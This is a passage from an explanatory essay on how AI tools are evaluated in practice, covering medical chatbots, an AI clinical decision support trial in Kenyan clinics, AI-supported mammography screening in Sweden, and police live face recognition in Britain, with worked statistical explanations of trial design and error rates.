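Doctors learn a great deal by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account agreed with the final diagnosis. Most tests of chatbots leave out this questioning because they begin after someone has already put the problem into clear words.

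The largest study of whether a chatbot can do it comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited users of the Fitbit health app to describe their own symptoms, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four kept asking questions, either the standard ones medical students learn or ones the model chose.

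Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other clinician, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a gap that could be chance. To check whether the results were specific to Fitbit users, the researchers also used an automated grader to score the chatbot's accuracy for them and for 1,509 people surveyed from the general US population. The grader rated the chatbot 77.7% accurate for the Fitbit users and 72.6% for the others.

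This is strong evidence that a chatbot can reduce the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial by asking users for what they leave out. The accuracy figures are less certain. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may have clearer or more serious symptoms than those who do not. Some of these participants had their diagnosis before the conversation, and knowing it may have influenced how they described their symptoms. The chatbot also outperformed clinicians, but the clinicians worked from transcripts of its interviews and could not ask their own questions.

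Breda and colleagues did not measure what the users concluded or did. A person who reads five possible diagnoses, one of them right, faces much the same task as the Oxford participants who failed to pick the right suggestion.

Google has also tried its medical chatbot AMIE on patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. The chatbot took their medical histories and suggested possible diagnoses while physicians watched. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations and that the study had no comparison group. By the rule of three, no stops among 98 patients is compatible with a true rate of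 safety stops of up to about 3%, and patients at home would have no physician watching.

Cotte and colleagues looked at patients' plans and their actual care after they used an AI symptom checker, as Xi reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026). The patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This is encouraging, but a tool built only to assess symptoms may work quite differently from a general chatbot, and a change in people's plans is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomly chosen group that didn't use the tool.

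The first loss has therefore probably shrunk, at least for chatbots that interview their users. It is still unclear whether people have become better at acting on a chatbot's advice. A larger trial in China could help to answer this. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology randomly assigned 6,360 members of the public to use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. They plan to compare people's decisions with their first guesses, the model's own answers and doctors' answers. They finished collecting data in July 2025 but do not appear to have published any results.

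## Two medical trials: clinics in Kenya and breast screening in Sweden

Clinicians can examine a patient and overrule bad advice, so a language model might do more good by advising them than by advising the public. Researchers in Kenya tested this with written cases, in thousands of ordinary clinic visits, and in a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening produced firmer evidence, though on a narrower question.

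### Written cases and real visits

The cheapest way to test a medical AI system is on written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Five language models and a group of 51 doctors answered as if advising the nurse, and six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of 11 criteria. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, and the doctors averaged 2.86. But more than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote by hand in a workshop, so they may have left out things they would do for a real patient. The study also didn't test how clinic staff do with a model's help, which is what a clinic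 needs to know.

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, could test that. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its records software. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate comments on the notes.

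In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these visits. The advice dealt with all or most of the medical issues in 97% of them, but in 62% the clinicians changed nothing in their notes. In 115 visits (7.8%) the advice included something harmful, and clinicians adopted 67 of these suggestions (58%) at least in part. The reviewers also found safety concerns in the clinicians' own first notes in 547 visits, and the tool reduced the risk in only 118 of those (22%). Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

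In early 2025 Penda gave a second version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. This version checks the notes as the clinician fills them in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning but may ignore its advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, got a yellow signal to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

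*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

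The raters agreed only a little more than chance would produce (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a difference than to have created one. A more serious problem is that they judged the notes and never saw the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. Some visits may have looked better only because the clinician recorded more of what they would have done anyway. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed an even larger fall in treatment errors (19% and 22%), perhaps because clinicians had learned from the tool to write notes that such models rate highly.

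The result also depended on a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. At first, clinicians who could see the red warnings left about as many unresolved as colleagues who could not. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with one another, and the share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% after that. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors work there.

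### The randomised trial

The trial began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

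This is a cluster-randomised trial, because chance assigned each officer, together with all of that officer's patients, to a group. If chance had assigned each patient separately, an officer could have learned something from the tool with one patient and used it with the next, who was supposed to be in the control group. The disadvantage is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less new information. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of patients a trial needs:

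design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how similar the results of one officer's patients are, from 0 (no more similar than those of patients seen by different officers) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues planned for 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. Even with this slight similarity, 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

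The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each possible failure.

Among the 9,347 patients in the analysis, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw percentages, but its odds were lower with the tool after adjustment, and neither difference is statistically significant.

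The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. The odds of failure were 102 ÷ 4,591, or 0.0222, with the tool and 94 ÷ 4,560, or 0.0206, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. An odds ratio of 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer events if the events are rare, but reading it this way can mislead when they are common. If 80% of one group and 60% of another recover, the odds are 4 and 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.7, although recovery is only a third more common in the first group.

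### How adjustment can reverse a result

Patients differ from clinic to clinic, and by chance the AI group and the comparison group had different shares of patients from each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

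| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in both clinics but worse in the total because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each clinic and each officer a separate starting level of risk, so it mostly compares patients in similar circumstances. They do not report failure rates by clinic, so the uneven split of patients is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the reversal.

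The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it barely changed when the researchers also adjusted for age, diagnosis and time of day (0.72, interval 0.50 to 1.03). But there were only 196 failures in total, so a few unusual clinics or officers could have shifted it. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

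Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a failure, but slightly more did. The trial's abstract errs in the other direction when it concludes that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", because the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes a fall of a quarter or more as well as no effect.

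### Better notes and similar results for patients

The six physicians who judged the trial's outcomes also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan, and both confidence intervals were well above 1. These ratings are process measures, which describe the care, while treatment failure is mostly an outcome measure. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* traces the distinction to Donabedian, who argued in 1966 that good processes should lead to good outcomes. Process measures are more sensitive to small differences, according to *Developing quality indicators for physician-staffed emergency medical services*, which makes them attractive for a short study. But *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer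 care* explains that a process is a valid measure of quality only if it helps patients.

The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear change in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure, though the intervals were wide. In 1,000 visits with a red warning, officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. The physicians rated 92% of those warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so officers often did not fully follow sound advice. Penda added no special incentives to follow it this time.

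The care may also have improved without much effect on the patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. In the earlier study, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet eight days later only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone said they were not feeling better.

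That allows a rough estimate of the tool's effect on treatment failures. If every failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of errors of all kinds, failures would also fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or two or three fewer per 1,000 patients. The true effect could be smaller, since some failures have nothing to do with errors, or larger, if the tool mainly prevents serious errors.

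Outcome measures have weaknesses too. Fourteen days is a short time, and if Njeri had sent home the boy with the heart defect, he might well have counted as a success. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who did not (7.9% compared with 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

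The two groups may also have been more alike than intended. Many officers in the control group had probably used some version of AI Consult before, since all the clinics had the first version in 2024 and half of the clinicians in 15 clinics had just spent 11 weeks with the second. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who used the tool learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger warnings. If officers in the control group remembered those lessons, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on clinicians who had never used it.

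### How many patients a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two percentages p₁ and p₂ with that power, and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a trial needs about this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many people. The table gives the total for both groups, multiplied by the trial's design effect of 1.5.

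| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.75% | about 139,000 |
| Hospital stay or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | about 164,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial for the first row, hoping to halve treatment failures. They aimed for 9,000 patients, partly to allow for those they would lose touch with. Halving failures would be a remarkable result for a tool that reduces errors by an eighth, so a trial of this size was unlikely to settle whether the tool helps patients. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. This matches the third row, though the article does not include the size of the difference he had in mind.

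The trial provides evidence against a very large effect. An odds ratio of 0.5, or about half as many failures, lies just outside the interval. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This range comes from a different statistical model and allows for a somewhat larger benefit than the interval for the odds ratio does. Both results make a substantial increase in failures unlikely.

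The trial was too small to show whether the tool affects rare harms. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The odds ratio is again 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could be 70% lower with the tool or nearly twice as high. The researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events, and decided not to extend the trial.

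Reviewers did not attribute any of the serious events to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no such event among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could cause about 250 serious events annually without any appearing in the trial. That is an upper limit, and the tool may well prevent more harm than it causes. Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty detecting rare harms, since fatal crashes are even rarer.

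### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally examine each one. In the MASAI trial, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The reading work fell by 44%, compared with the 50% it would have fallen if every mammogram had needed only one reader.

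A single reader might miss more cancers. To check this, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, they counted interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The numbers of cancers in the table are calculated from the published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

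| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity was the same, so AI caused no more false alarms. In the AI group, about 30% of the women called back for further tests had cancer, compared with 25% in the other group. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so this difference could be due to chance.

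MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so AI passed narrowly. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, which the trial did not set out to do, the upper end would have had to be below 1.

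The result is compatible with an 18% rise in interval cancers, or about three more for every 10,000 women, so a pass does not mean that the two methods are equally good. The statistical margin reflects a medical and political judgment about whether such a rise is acceptable in return for nearly halving the reading work. But fixing the margin in advance follows Halsey's advice to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter.

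The Kenyan result would have passed the same test, since the upper end of its interval was 1.08. But Agweyu and colleagues had set no margin, and anyone who chooses a margin after seeing the data can choose one that the result will pass.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. The extra cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, even if interval cancers had not fallen. Some of these extra cancers would have been found in a later round, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused trouble, so detecting them would be overdiagnosis and could lead to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers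 a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could provide a better test, because if AI finds the same cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer of them next time.

### What made the Swedish answer firmer

The precision of a result like this depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of participants. The Swedish trial had eleven times as many participants as the Kenyan one, but it recorded about 175 interval cancers, compared with 196 treatment failures in Kenya, and the two confidence intervals are about equally wide in relative terms. The Swedish trial had to be large because interval cancers are so rare. With 9,347 women, it would have recorded about 15.

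The choice of question helped more, because the researchers could answer it with this many events. They only had to rule out a 20% increase, whereas the Kenyan trial tested for an improvement and could have detected only a very large one. MASAI did find a clear improvement in cancer detection, for which it had about 600 events. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the increase as 29%, with an interval from 9% to 51%. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller increase that just missed statistical significance.

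Breast screening is also a much narrower task than clinic work. A radiologist has to decide whether an image shows signs of cancer, and further tests then establish whether the woman has it. A clinical officer may see a feverish baby, a skin rash and a case of high blood pressure within an hour, and no single measure captures good care for all three. Agweyu and colleagues had to combine events as different as a return visit and a death, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled on the right outcome for such a general tool. Sánchez's review found the same difference in other research. AI made doctors better at spotting things in images, but in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%.

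A narrow task also makes AI easier to put to use. The Swedish software determined how many radiologists would read each image, so part of its effect did not depend on anyone taking its advice. In the Kenyan trial, and in the Oxford study of members of the public, the AI's whole effect depended on people taking its advice.

Cancers are also easier to trace than treatment failures. Sweden has a national cancer register, so researchers there can find out about a diagnosis even if the woman never returns to the same clinic. In Kenya, the research assistants had to telephone thousands of patients. They lost only 90 to follow-up, but the earlier study, which relied on Penda's routine calls, got no answer from about 60%.

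### Other countries, other software and deaths

Much of the benefit in Sweden came from replacing a second reader. Germany also uses two radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so AI could save work there too. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to save, so AI would need to find more cancers or cause fewer false alarms to be worth using. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes programmes that have tried AI as a third reader after two radiologists. That may find more cancers, but MASAI is not evidence for it, because MASAI used the same software in a different role. Studies of AI in other screening programmes have reported 17% and 18% more cancers found, but they did not assign women at random.

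The result also comes from only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share did not improve (44.5% compared with 45.0%). An upgrade can therefore improve test results without finding more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

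Those Norwegian figures also show why testing software on old images cannot replace a trial. The software gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms taken before an interval cancer, but the best estimate from the trial was that using it reduced these cancers by 12%. A high score only helps if a radiologist then sees something suspicious enough to call the woman back, and some cancers are barely visible at that stage.

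Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but none of the published MASAI analyses measured deaths. Interval cancers are more closely related to that goal than the number of cancers found, because they are the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging but could be chance. Deaths are rarer than interval cancers and may come many years later, so even a trial of this size might not show whether AI changes how many women die.

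## Police face recognition: laboratory error rates and errors on the street

Like doctors who screen for cancer, police who scan a crowd for wanted people have the problem that almost everyone they check is not what they are looking for. According to Policing Insight, all British forces can search stored photographs for a face from a security camera. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales also use live face recognition, which compares people in the street with a list of wanted or missing people. The best programs make very few mistakes in laboratory tests, but one program that police use recognised 89% of the people it should have in one street test and 51% in another.

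### From a face to an alert

A face recognition program converts a picture of a face into a template, a series of numbers that represents its features. It then scores how similar two templates are. If the score reaches a threshold the user has chosen, the program reports a match. Two pictures of one person usually score higher than pictures of two people, but not always, because age and lighting change how a face looks and some strangers look alike. Raising the threshold therefore produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

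Each program scores matches on its own scale. Essex Police once said it would set its threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. Campaigners pointed out that the figure came from a test of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

At a passport gate, the program compares the traveller with a single photo, the one in the passport. Police searches compare one face with every photo on a list. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that a search needs a higher similarity threshold to be as secure as the passport check, because every extra photo is another chance of a false match. Detectives with a picture of an unknown suspect often use no threshold. The program then returns the most similar faces in the database, even if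 the suspect is not in it.

### What the American tests measure

The US agency NIST runs the best-known tests. One of its one-to-one tests, described by the software company ROC (2025), compares visa application photos with pictures from border checks. It measures how often a program fails to match two pictures of the same person when the threshold is set to allow one false match per million comparisons. NIST's largest search test uses police mugshots of 12 million people.

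Edakoth and colleagues report that, on the kind of images governments use, modern programs have a miss rate below 1% and make fewer than one false match per million comparisons. In searches, one leading program missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The best rate is probably lower now. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it placed first in the mugshot search and cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% in a year.

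NIST warned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Cameras on a shopping street record people who are not posing.

### How false alerts multiply

Suppose that f is the chance of a false match in one comparison, N is the number of photos on the list and M is the number of passers-by who are not on it. As long as N × f is small:

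chance that a passer-by causes a false alert = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

expected number of false alerts ≈ M × N × f

If a program makes one false match per million comparisons and police use it to check 50,000 passers-by against a list of 10,000 people, each passer-by has a 1% chance of causing a false alert. Police can therefore expect about 500 false alerts. If 20 people on the list also walk past and the program recognises 18 of them, fewer than 4% of the alerts are correct. Doubling either the list or the crowd doubles the false alerts.

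Live systems need a much stricter setting. The British test described below implies about one false match per 100 million comparisons. At that rate, this example would produce five false alerts, and about 78% of all alerts would be correct.

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong and that each person passes the camera once. But blurred photos cause more errors than sharp ones, and a person who resembles someone on the list may set off an alert on every visit.

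### One program in two British tests

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested Corsight Apollo 4, the software that Essex Police uses. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. In the crowds, 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, each walked past the cameras about ten times. The NPL replayed the video against a list of 180,000 police photos, with and without photos of the volunteers. It then scaled down the number of false alerts to estimate how many there would be with shorter lists.

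| Threshold | Volunteers on the list recognised | False alerts with a list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 passes |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none in the test |

Essex uses a threshold of 55. Compared with 45, this loses 4.5 points of recognition but cuts false alerts by a factor of seven.

In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford. At the same threshold, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist.

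The NPL's conditions were easier in several ways. It used photos taken on the same day as the video, while police photos may be years old. The weather was sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. Even within its test, recognition ranged from 84% on one day to 93% on another. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how many wanted people a deployment catches, though it comes from one town.

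Ordinary police records cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows which people on the list walked past unrecognised. One check by Essex fits the lower figure. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports that the force replayed video from a deployment that had produced four correct alerts. At a threshold of 40, the system found four more people who appeared to be on the list.

The Cambridge researchers suggested a lower threshold. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, doubted that a threshold of 51 was worthwhile, because it would raise the recognition rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 0.23 points. The false alarm figure appears to be for the NPL's list of 180,000. With Essex's lists, which average about 2,000, the increase would be about one false alert per 39,000 people.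 The gain in recognition could also be larger on the street, where the system misses more people.

### Differences by sex and ethnicity

In the NPL's test, the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men at threshold 55, the highest and lowest rates among six groups. The NPL compared all six groups together and found no statistically significant difference. The gap between Black and white men is about three standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance if these two groups had been chosen in advance. But more Black volunteers came on the day with the highest recognition rate, which explains part of the gap.

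The Cambridge study found a statistically significant difference in the same direction, of about ten percentage points between Black and white participants. The system also recognised men more often than women. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that this system is more likely to recognise a wanted Black person than a wanted white person.

There is much less evidence on false alerts. At threshold 55, the NPL recorded seven, involving only three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that five of the seven were for the woman. With so few people, the true rate could easily be a fifth of the estimate or nearly three times as high. Two of the 111 Black volunteers had a false alert, compared with none of the 168 white volunteers. But by the rule of three, none in 168 is compatible with a true rate of 1.8%, which is the rate observed among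 the Black volunteers.

The National Physical Laboratory calls the system equitable at a threshold of 55, partly because the differences are not statistically significant. But only three people had false alerts at that threshold, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. At a threshold of 45, where 27 people had false alerts, the false alert rate with the full watchlist was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.1% for white volunteers. False alerts are rarer at 55, but nothing suggests that this difference disappears.

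A better argument for the NPL's conclusion is that false alert rates are low for everyone when the watchlist is short. Police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. For Black women at threshold 55, the NPL's figures imply a rate of about one in 12,000 with a watchlist of 1,800, and one in 1,200 with a watchlist of 18,000, which is barely within the guidance. Both estimates depend on a single woman's result.

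Small numbers also limit the Cambridge result. Four of the six people whom the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Three or more would be Black 17% of the time, so the finding depends on a single misidentification. Jennings nevertheless summarises the study as showing no disparity in incorrect identifications.

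Essex relied partly on NIST results from 2022 when it chose the software. In those results, false-match rates ranged from 0.0005 for white women to 0.0011 for Black women. Jennings presents this gap as a "bias differential" of only 0.0006, but subtracting one small rate from another always gives a small number, and the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women.

Researchers can get larger samples by generating faces. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) used 4,991 synthetic people and found that one system's false-match rate on video for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times the average. Such results still need checking against real faces, which may differ in ways that affect the scores.

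### What police records count

Essex Police reported that its first 76 deployments scanned 2.59 million faces and produced about 350 alerts, four of them false. That is about one false alert in every 90 alerts, or one in every 650,000 faces. The first rate matters to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert, and the second to someone walking past the camera.

In 2019, independent researchers and London's Metropolitan Police disagreed about the error rate in the force's face recognition trials because they used different denominators. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the researchers found only eight of 42 matches correct, so 81% of the matches were wrong. The police cited an error rate of 0.1%, calculated by dividing the errors by the number of faces scanned.

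At the NPL's estimated rate, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, about 50 false alerts would be expected among 2.59 million faces, but Essex recorded four. The estimate is imprecise, and the NPL's volunteers and watchlist probably included a larger share of Black and Asian people than the crowds and watchlist in Essex. Some false alerts may also have gone unrecognised. Essex Police lists 145 alerts from 16 deployments in 2026 and classes them all as correct, but it lists only 118 "positive interventions". If officers never spoke to the other 27 people, they could only have judged those matches from the pictures.

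Two of the four false alerts came from very low-quality photos on the list. In a third, the two people looked alike and the score was barely above the threshold. The fourth involved a side-on photo of a missing child and scored 75, although the NPL had seen no false alert above 61. The NPL's list consisted of standard police photos, so its test could not measure how the system performs with family snapshots.

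Essex Police stopped using live face recognition in August 2025, began rejecting small images and resumed in April 2026. The supplier has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By the rule of three, the true false match rate could still be as high as one in 118,000.

### After the program finds a match

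In Essex, an officer compares the two pictures before anyone approaches the person. This check can catch errors but also add them. One of the 16 deployments in 2026 had an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alert, so officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct match.

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people catch false matches by showing 801 untrained reviewers pairs of faces that four commercial programs had confused. The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of thresholds and 21% of those from the strictest, because a strict threshold leaves only the closest look-alikes. But the strictest range produces about a hundredth as many false matches, so the total number that reviewers accept would still be about 40 times smaller.

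The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. The researchers had picked difficult pairs, and trained officers would probably do better. But the reviewers did not know that a program had already matched the faces, and an officer who knew this might be more likely to agree.

In the United States, police sometimes show a witness a photo lineup that includes the person a face recognition program suggested. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested such lineups on 104 students. Each student learned a man's face, then looked for him among six photos. In the lineups that did not include him, the researchers replaced him with the person in a database whose face was most similar to his. Students picked this innocent man in about 8% of these lineups when the database held 500 or 5,000 images, and in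 20% when it held 24,000.

A larger database is more likely to contain someone who looks very much like the culprit. The witness may choose that person because of the same resemblance that led the program to select them, so the choice is not independent confirmation. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and the 20% could be quite different with other faces. But police databases can be thousands of times larger than the experiment's, which should make close look-alikes more common.

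### Wrongful arrests without a denominator

Argueta and colleagues name nine people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken choice from a lineup. In Robert Williams's case in Michigan, the search covered 49 million photos, and an examiner reviewed 243 candidates and selected the one the program had ranked ninth. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Police used an old driving-licence photo of her in the lineup although a newer one was available. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

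These nine cases show that face recognition can lead to wrongful arrests, but not how often it does. Nine wrongful arrests would be about one in 1,100 if police ran 10,000 searches, but about one in a million if they ran ten million. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of searches, how many led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were correct. There may be other wrongful arrests that never became public. The known cases also don't show whether face recognition causes more wrongful arrests than the methods it replaces, since witnesses make mistakes without it too.

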